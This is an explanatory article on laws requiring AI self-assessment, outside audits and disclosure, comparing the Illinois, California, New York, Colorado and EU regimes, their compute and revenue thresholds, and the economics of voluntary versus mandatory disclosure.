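# Laws that require AI self-assessment, outside audits and standard disclosure

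## The three requirements and the reasons for them

Self-assessment, third-party assessment and disclosure are three duties that governments place on companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). In a self-assessment, the organisation responsible for an AI system examines the system or its own controls around it. In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines them. Disclosure means publishing information about the system or filing it with an authority, and the law usually specifies what information to include. Some laws impose these duties outright. Others reward companies that take them on, for example with protection from certain lawsuits.

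Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it, and an employer uses the model to read job applications and rank the applicants. The company is the developer (EU law calls it the "provider"), and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Before release, the developer might test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The employer might check whether the rankings put women or older people lower than they should. Both are self-assessments, though of different things. If the developer pays an outside laboratory to run the weapons tests, or the employer pays an outside statistician to check the rankings, those are third-party assessments. The developer might then publish a model card, a document describing the model, its uses, limits and test results, and the employer might tell applicants that software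 ranked them.

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, contains all three requirements. The largest developers will have to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations), and hire an independent auditor every year. The framework and the audit deal with catastrophic risk, and other laws cover harms such as an employer's software ranking a job applicant unfairly.

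### Evaluations, audits and certificates

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, found that people who write about AI oversight often treat auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance as the same thing. Its example of the trouble this causes is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to make it fail. Some teams do it to discover harms that nobody foresaw, and they need a broad mix of testers with few restrictions. Others do it to find out whether a particular safeguard works, and they need specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. A law that only required the developer to "red-team the model" would let it choose the easier exercise.

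An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do and produces a result, such as how many weapons questions the model answered or how many ranks lower it placed women. An audit compares evidence with stated criteria and ends in a signed conclusion about whether the company met them. In the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Goodman (2024) defined an audit as an evaluation "of performance and/or process against transparent criteria" and reserved the word for independent work. Although this definition makes audits a kind of evaluation, separating the two helps when reading statutes, because a developer can pass an audit of its procedures in a year when no outsider has tested its model.

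The criteria for an audit matter as much as the auditor's independence. Goodman noted that an audit can either verify only the company's claims or assess whether the system is trustworthy regardless of those claims. If a company claims only that its screening tool reads applications quickly, an auditor doing the first kind of audit can confirm the speed without checking for discrimination.

Certification adds a formal statement by a body that a product, process or person meets a published standard. Other people can rely on that statement without seeing the evidence. The EU's version for products is the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. EU law lets many companies carry out this procedure themselves, without an outside inspector.

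Outside assessors do two different jobs. Some produce new facts, for example by testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Others analyse evidence that the company or someone else has already produced, as the evaluation group METR did when it reviewed the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The two jobs require different skills, and Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued that the literature on AI auditing wrongly treats them as one. He suspects that outsiders will need to generate only a small part of the facts that matter for judging risk. If he is right, most third-party assessment will depend on the quality of self-assessment, because outsiders will mainly check reasoning based on the company's own measurements.

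Bogen sorted assessments by how independent they are. A developer's own staff have the most access and can do the most thorough work, but their employer controls what they examine and which findings are released. An outside verifier who is reasonably indifferent to the result gives more assurance. The most independent assessors accept no limits on what they ask or how they describe their findings. An assessment's independence does not determine its breadth. An independent researcher might measure only the gap between men's and women's rankings, while the developer's own team might search for any kind of harm.

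### What the public, customers and regulators receive

In the hiring example, three audiences need different information. Applicants need a short notice in plain language that says software took part in the decision, what it considered and how to object. The employer, a business customer, needs enough technical detail, including intended uses, known weaknesses and test conditions, to decide whether the model suits the job and to run its own checks. A regulator may need material that nobody should publish, such as a description of how a tester got the model to give dangerous instructions.

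The Illinois act divides its disclosures roughly along these lines. With each new frontier model, the developer publishes a report on its website that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which a customer such as the employer would want. The developer also sends the state's emergency management agency summaries of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months, and the act exempts these summaries from freedom-of-information requests. Auditors see unredacted material, and the public gets a redacted version of their report.

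Buck calls one form of this "evidence-laundering", and says he does not mean it as an insult. The assessor sees private evidence and tells the public only the conclusion. This protects trade secrets, but readers who cannot see the facts have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as their honesty. Publishing the facts removes that need but gives the developer more to lose by cooperating.

### Why disclosure might spread without a law

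All three duties respond to unequal knowledge. The developer knows more about its model than the employer does, the employer knows more about the ranking than the applicants do, and a regulator starts out knowing less than either company. Buying the product does not fully close the employer's gap, because an employer who hires from the top of a ranked list never sees how the people at the bottom would have done.

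Economists have a well-known argument that the market will close the gap by itself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the theory and the evidence that followed. In a market where sellers know their own quality, buyers do not, and a seller can prove its quality at no cost, the best seller discloses to separate itself from the rest. Buyers then lower their estimate of every seller that stayed silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this "unravelling". If it worked fully, a law that made sellers disclose would cost money without giving buyers any new information.

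For example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, measured by what an informed buyer would pay. If no seller discloses, buyers pay the average, 50, so every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. The sellers who remain silent then average 25, so those above 25 disclose, then those above 12.5, and so on towards zero.

Now let disclosure cost an amount c. The cost covers testing and paperwork, and for an AI developer it would also cover trade secrets that leak to rivals. A seller of quality x who discloses keeps x − c. If everyone below x stays silent, buyers pay silent sellers their average, which is x/2. The seller at the margin is indifferent between the two:

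x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

If disclosure costs 10, the process begins as before, but disclosing is worthwhile only for sellers at least 10 above the average of those who stay silent. The cut-off falls from 60 to 40, then to 30, 25 and 22.5, and eventually settles at 20, so one seller in five never discloses. For any cost c, all sellers below 2c stay silent, so nobody discloses if the cost is 50 or more. Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982) proved the general result that costly disclosure stops at a threshold.

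This is closer to a case against a mandate than a case for one. The silent fifth sell at 10, the average value of their goods, so buyers as a group are not overpaying. If a law forced those sellers to disclose, a seller of quality 15 would keep 5 instead of 10, and a seller of quality 5 would lose money on the sale. Buyers would gain nothing on average. Jovanovic concluded that mandatory disclosure is socially excessive when cost is the only reason for silence.

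Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, raised a practical version of this objection in response to the NTIA report. According to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she wanted policies that would lead American businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers, and feared that the report's approach would have them hire "more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks, which she thought more adaptable. If cost is the only obstacle to disclosure, the arithmetic supports her position, and the case for compulsion needs a different justification.

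### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Dranove and Jin listed eight assumptions behind the unravelling result. Quality has a single dimension, sellers know their own quality, and disclosure is free. Rival sellers do not act strategically towards one another. Buyers will pay for any improvement, all want the same thing, draw the right inference when a seller discloses nothing, and know the range of quality on offer. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI.

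The model's most serious failure is its assumption that the person who buys the product is also the person whom bad quality hurts. In the hiring example, the employer pays and the applicant bears the harm. With a frontier AI model, the victims may have no connection to any sale. The Illinois act defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If buyers pay nothing extra for the safety of strangers, disclosing it brings a seller no revenue and still costs c, so even the safest seller stays silent.

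Buyers usually care a little about safety because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Suppose they pay for only a quarter of the value that safety has for everyone. A seller then does equally well by disclosing or staying silent when x/4 − c = x/8, so sellers with x below 8c stay silent. With c = 10, the silent share rises from one seller in five to four in five.

A mandate alone does not solve this, because an employer who does not care about unfair rankings will not start to care when a document describes them. The information has to reach someone who will act on it, such as a regulator, a court or the applicants, which is a good reason for AI laws to require disclosure to people other than the customer.

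Developers also do not fully know the quality of their own models. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives three reasons: nobody can reliably build evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure, it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter. A disclosure law can add to this ignorance. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994) found that when information is costly to gather, a duty to disclose can lead sellers to gather less of it. Dranove and Jin gave the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them. A developer who must publish every dangerous result has the same reason not to look for them. Combining disclosure with a duty of self-assessment is therefore useful, because it prevents a company from complying by staying ignorant.

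Unravelling also depends on buyers treating silence as a bad sign and on sellers being able to prove what they disclose. Restaurants have generally not shown their hygiene reports until the law required it. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association fought a plan to make restaurants in Los Angeles County display hygiene grades, even though unravelling should have led the better restaurants to volunteer theirs. An employer can seldom check a developer's statement about its own tests. Outside assessors can supply proof, but many are paid by the companies they assess.

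NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) compared early disclosure documents, such as model cards, that developers had released voluntarily. Most followed the same published template, but they differed in how much they disclosed. Meta's model card for LLaMA broke down the training data by source, with 67% from one web collection. The card for the next version, LLaMA 2, described the data only as a new mix of publicly available data. Google's card for PaLM 2 covered intended uses and limitations but gave little information on training data. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, how it trained the model or how it built the dataset. BigScience, an open research project, published a model card, a detailed data card and a technical paper for its BLOOMZ model.

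Under full unravelling, customers would have assumed GPT-4 was the worst of these, when it was the most capable model on public sale. The comparison is limited because developers mostly withheld information about how they made their models, and customers could judge capability by trying them. It is much harder to learn by trying a model whether it treats job applicants fairly or could help build a weapon. NTIA also pointed out that readers of such uneven documents cannot tell whether a developer left something out deliberately or does not know it.

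Two more of the failures in Dranove and Jin's review apply to AI. Disclosure can depress demand for a whole industry, which is why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the harm from smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. A frontier developer that described its model's dangers in detail could likewise alarm its competitors' customers as well as its own. A law that makes sellers report only one aspect of quality may also lead them to neglect the others. Hospital report cards, for example, encouraged some providers to avoid the sickest patients. If the tests required by an AI law cover only some of what can go wrong, developers may similarly neglect the rest.

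### Older laws and the NTIA report

Governments imposed all three duties long before AI. Dranove and Jin traced mandatory disclosure in the United States to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Under the Securities and Exchange Act of 1934, public companies file unaudited accounts every quarter and audited accounts every year, a combination that writers on AI still borrow. Private certification is older than both laws. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported whether they were safe.

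The EU AI Act comes from a different tradition, European product law. Under that law, makers of goods such as toys and machinery check their own products against legal requirements and keep a technical file that supports the result. For some riskier products, they also bring in a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to do the assessment. AI laws draw on both traditions. The US frontier laws are closer to company audits, which check whether an organisation's statements about itself are true, while the EU's rules for high-risk systems are closer to product law, which governs whether a product is fit to sell.

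In April 2023 NTIA asked the public how the United States should hold AI companies to account, and received more than 1,440 comments. Goodman's report of March 2024 described accountability as a chain in which disclosure, documentation and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation contributes to consequences such as liability, regulation and lost sales. In eight recommendations, she said federal agencies should write guidelines for AI audits, improve standard disclosures, and help work out how liability rules apply to AI. They should also fund people, tools and research. Finally, they should require independent evaluation of high-risk systems as needed, build the capacity to keep registers of these systems and of audits, and require sound practices from government suppliers.

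The report built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and Congress did not take up the report's programme. The chain is still a useful test for any of the laws that followed, because a disclosure that nobody evaluates, or an audit that has no consequences, does not change the developer's incentives.

### The main laws in December 2026

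In the United States, states have acted before Congress. Illinois was the third to legislate on large AI developers, after California and New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out its yearly outside audit as going beyond the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of frontier models sell everywhere. Congress could still override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports that by late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the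 November elections concerned electricity costs.

Colorado, by contrast, has dropped its plan to require self-assessment. Its first AI act, which never took effect, would have required yearly impact assessments of high-risk systems. The replacement omits them but keeps duties to disclose information and keep records, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. An employer whose software materially influences a rejection will have to describe the tool's role to the applicant within 30 days, CFO Dive reports. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

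The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeping its assessments but postponing many of them. Hiring software is among the high-risk uses whose deadlines it moved, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for that group as 2 December 2027. New York City's narrower law is already in force and covers only automated tools for hiring and promotion.

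| Law | Status in December 2026 | Self-assessment | Third-party assessment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force in stages; rules for hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027 | Yes | For some high-risk systems | Yes |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | No audit duty | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, then amended | Yes | No audit duty | Yes |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted; state filing from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Yes | Yearly audit | Yes |
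| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 unless litigation delays it | No impact assessment | No | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | No | Yearly bias audit | Yes |

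## Which developers and systems are covered

California, New York and Illinois decide which developers must comply based on the computing used to develop a model and the developer's yearly revenue. The EU AI Act also has a computing threshold for general-purpose models, but most of its assessment duties depend on what a system is for. Once a law applies, events such as releasing or substantially changing a model trigger particular duties. Legislators left out smaller companies on purpose, but other gaps look less deliberate, and a developer could easily use some of them.

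### Training compute

The operations that count towards the states' 10^26 threshold are single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition. Engineers commonly estimate a model's total like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four more when training corrects the prediction, which gives the 6. A model with 3 × 10^11 parameters and 6 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about

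6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 operations,

which is just above the threshold. With 5.5 × 10^13 tokens the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, and the model would fall outside all three laws. Cutting the data by a twelfth would probably cost little in performance.

Under the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes computing used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If the developer added 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to the smaller run, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26 and the model would be a frontier model. The computing that a finished model uses to answer questions does not count, even though models often do better when they work on a problem for longer.

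The EU threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its provider extra duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. If the developer in the example used only a tenth of the data, training its model would take 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold but far below the American one.

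A compute test is useful because a developer can work out the result before training starts. But compute only roughly predicts what a model can do, since better data and methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Outsiders also struggle to check the figure when a developer keeps the model's size secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) could cite only outside analysts' estimates, which put just a few models above 10^26 operations.

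### Revenue

A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Suppose the developer of the 1.08 × 10^26 model offers it in all three states. The table shows its main duties from January 2028, when the last Illinois requirement begins.

| Duty | Revenue of $400 million | Revenue of $600 million |
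|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
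| File a statement of ownership and contacts (New York and Illinois) | No | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year (Illinois) | No | Yes |

Smaller developers' duties are also weaker than they look, because in both the Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers.

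Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing would have only the basic duties, whatever models it had trained. Revenue growth also takes effect with a delay, so a company that grew from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. A company cannot easily stay below the threshold by moving sales to a subsidiary, because the laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control. They do not include the revenue of an investor without control.

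New York first chose a test based on spending, which would have covered even a laboratory with no sales. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the 2025 version applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York also exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI.

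The Obernolte–Trahan draft in Congress would narrow coverage further. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. The laboratory with no sales would have none of the duties in the table.

### Building on another model

Now suppose that the $600 million company only fine-tunes a model, using 10^24 operations, after another firm trained it with 3 × 10^26. The company is not a frontier developer in California or New York, even though the model is far above the threshold, because both states define the term by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise interprets the New York law as excluding companies that only use, license, host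 or build on other developers' models. The Illinois General Assembly left out the words about the person's own computing. The natural reading is still the same, but there is more room to argue that the original training counts.

This rule excludes thousands of ordinary software companies. A company could also strip the safeguards from a powerful open model without becoming a frontier developer, because doing so takes very little computing. The EU uses a relative test. The Commission suggested in July 2025 guidelines that a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For this open model, that would be 10^26 operations, so the company would again fall well short.

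Two firms could also try to split one training run between them so that neither reached the threshold alone. New York and Illinois address this by defining a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

Distillation is another way to get a capable model with less computation. The New York State Senate defined it in the 2025 bill as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. If the smaller model has 3 × 10^10 parameters and learns from 10^13 tokens, training it takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, which is one-sixtieth of the total for the large model in the first example and far too little to make it a frontier model. A developer that trained both models would need a transparency report only for the large one, even if nearly all its customers used the small one. A separate company that trained only the small one would not need a report.

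The 2025 version of the New York law covered distilled models that used more than $5 million of computing. The final version has no such clause, which is a loss because a distilled model can keep much of the larger model's ability.

### Release, modification and internal use

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. None of the three state laws defines a substantial modification. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it largely determines when it owes a report. A developer that improves its model in many small steps might publish few reports. Smaller frontier developers have no framework, so the public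 may never learn how they decide.

EU law is more specific about high-risk systems. It treats a modification as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

A developer can also run a powerful model for months without releasing it. The state laws therefore require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, a word the laws also leave undefined. In California and Illinois, the summaries of internal-use risk that these developers send the state are confidential. Amendments to the California bill removed the assessments from the public disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

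The EU AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. It can apply to a finished system that is only used internally. An employer that builds its own tool for ranking applicants and uses it in the EU has put the tool "into service", so the high-risk rules can apply even though the employer does not sell the tool.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

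The European Commission's (2026) draft guidelines describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first applies if the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device or toy, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second depends on a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

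Size is irrelevant to both. A five-person company that sells a simple program for ranking job applicants is covered, and so is a provider outside the EU if employers use its rankings in the EU. The list does not cover every danger, because it depends on a system's intended purpose. Nobody intends a general-purpose model to help plan a cyberattack, so the Act deals with that danger through its separate rules on systemic risk.

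The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 regulation that amended the Act, narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to the European Union's explanation, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes components meant only for convenience or better performance. The Commission's draft guidelines, published two months earlier, place more weight on the consequences of failure. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), under the draft, calling a component a "performance optimiser" does not exempt it if its realistic failure would create a physical hazard. The Commission will need to clarify in the final guidelines how the two approaches fit together.

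### Exemptions that providers grant themselves

A provider may decide for itself that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions. For hiring software, they might work like this:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by vacancy.
- It improves the result of work that a person has finished, for example by correcting the language in an interviewer's notes.
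- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, such as an unusual rejection, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

A tool that ranks job applicants will almost certainly count as high-risk. It evaluates personal data to predict how well someone would do a job, which is profiling under EU data protection law, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that, under the draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not merely preparatory.

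The draft guidelines also limit the ways companies can avoid the rules. If a vendor splits its ranking tool into a harmless "formatter" and a separate "scorer", the two connected systems may still count as one, according to Gowling WLG. Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement, such as a recruiter making the final decision, does not by itself take a listed use out of the high-risk class. A general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's marketing or examples make those uses foreseeable, according to Paul, Weiss. The firm also warns that employers who configure a general-purpose model to screen applicants may become the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

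A provider that claims an exemption writes down its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database, without needing an authority's approval in advance. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for exempted systems, but the EU's data protection bodies objected, and Parliament and the member states kept a simplified form of it in the Omnibus. They were right to keep it, because a provider has an interest in deciding that its own product is low-risk, and without registration a regulator would often learn of a bad decision only after someone complained.

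### The Digital Omnibus timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards, but the final law sets fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards do not exist. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

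| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duties begin to tell people about AI interactions and certain AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans begin on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images; generators already on sale before August must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission's deadline to identify where product laws already give equal protection |
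| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products; deadline for separate rules on AI in machinery |

### Companies, models or uses

A test based on how a system is used is the best fit for harms such as unfair hiring. A small program can reject people as unfairly as a frontier model can, so tests based on compute or revenue would not identify the systems that matter.

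Deciding who should be covered is harder for catastrophic risk. Duties that concern a single model, such as a report on each release, need some test of which models count. But frameworks, internal controls and audits concern the whole organisation, so a threshold based on the company suits them better. Such a threshold also makes it harder for a developer to avoid the law by making small adjustments to a single training run, but it may not cover a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature accepted this gap for now, saying in the act that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to legislate again.

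A year after the California law passed, the Carnegie Endowment returned to it in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. The report describes the law as a way of generating evidence about AI risks, much of which only the developers can supply. If that is the purpose, revenue is a poor test, because a laboratory with no customers may have evidence just as important as a company with $600 million in sales. The report also says California will have to respond to AI that automates AI research. A company could automate its research entirely in-house, before it had sold anything.

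A bill introduced in California in December 2026 would measure spending instead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The test would cover a laboratory with no revenue, and a developer could not avoid it by keeping every model just under 10^26 operations. Spending would probably be harder to audit than revenue, since a company has some freedom in deciding which salaries and computing bills count as research.

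### Who can change a threshold

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the act's definitions, but only the legislature can change the law. The department has to consider how simple the definitions are, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. A developer can predict training compute in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A listed company's revenue is easy to verify, but a private company's often is not. The department must also align with any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes.

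The Illinois emergency management agency can likewise only recommend changes, in yearly reports that start in 2029. But New York's Department of Financial Services, which can recommend changes from 2028, can also write rules to implement the act, and these could settle what "substantially modified" means. The 10^26 and $500 million figures are in the statute itself, so changing them would presumably still take a vote of the legislature.

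The EU can change its coverage faster because the Commission can use delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can use them to change the 10^25 threshold and, under set conditions, to amend the list of high-risk uses. It can also influence coverage through guidelines. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines on high-risk systems by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final ruling on whether a system is high-risk.

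## Self-assessment against requirements set by law

The EU, Canada and China require the organisation responsible for certain AI systems to assess them against criteria set by the state. A provider in the EU compiles a technical file and signs a declaration that its product complies. In Canada, federal departments fill in a questionnaire about their own systems, and the score determines which safeguards they must adopt. In China, a provider runs tests with numerical pass marks and sends the results to the regulator.

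### The EU's internal control procedure

From December 2027, the vendor of a new tool for ranking job applicants will have to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The vendor must manage risks throughout the tool's life, use suitable data for training and testing, and keep technical documentation. The tool must log events automatically, come with instructions for the employer, allow people to oversee it, and be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Article 17 also requires the vendor to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data handling and reporting serious incidents.

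Under Annex VI of the Act, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the vendor then checks that:

- its quality management system complies with Article 17;
- the tool, as described in the technical documentation, meets the requirements;
- the way it designed and developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

If the vendor is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years along with the file. It puts the CE mark on the product, registers the tool in an EU database and can then sell it throughout the EU without prior approval from any authority. AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces the Act's definition of the CE mark as a marking by which "a provider indicates" conformity. The mark on a hiring tool is therefore the vendor's own claim and does not show an employer that an inspector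 has seen the product.

Much of the procedure depends on judgement. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the tool ranks women five places lower, on average, than equally qualified men in a list of 100. The Act requires the vendor to look for bias that could lead to discrimination and to act against it. It sets no maximum gap, so the vendor has to decide whether five places is too many and be ready to defend the decision.

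Some of these tests need data that EU privacy law generally bars companies from using, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias. A 2026 amendment extended this permission to employers and other deployers but did not require them to look for bias.

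A substantial modification requires a new assessment, according to the German technology association VDE. Changes planned in advance are exempt. This is sensible for systems that keep learning after sale, but it also gives vendors a reason to describe their planned changes as broadly as possible.

Many existing tools will not need an assessment. If a hiring tool is already on the EU market on 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. A vendor that has lawfully sold one copy by then can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could use an unassessed tool indefinitely. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then delay improvements, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

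### Which systems can use internal control

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures for each type of high-risk system. Providers of AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and the other listed uses outside biometrics must assess their own systems through a procedure called internal control. A provider of a biometric system can normally choose internal control only after fully applying harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Otherwise the provider needs a notified body, which can require more tests or run its own under the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

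Manufacturers that put AI in regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. After the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still assess it, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Adding an AI safety component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

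Jacobs and colleagues argue that this reliance on product law leads to a risk classification that accounts too little for the dangers specific to AI, and they doubt that some of the borrowed procedures are suitable for assessing it. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of outside assessors, though they write in their own names. They know the procedures well, but their employer's work depends on outside assessment.

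VDE points out that the Commission can use a delegated act to extend the requirement for outside assessment beyond biometrics to other listed uses when the provider has not applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general terms, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into criteria an engineer can check. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

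The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still in development that month, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that went out for comment in May.

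A hiring vendor can therefore use a standard to check its own procedures, but not yet to decide whether its product is accurate or fair enough. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027, the vendor will have to use internal control, with no outside review, and work out for itself what the Act requires. That gives it more freedom to choose an easy test. A biometric provider without those standards would have to go to a notified body, unless the Commission had adopted common specifications.

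Who writes the standards matters more for AI than for toys or lifts, because a standard on bias may have to set how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. After a complaint, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts harmonised standards for AI.

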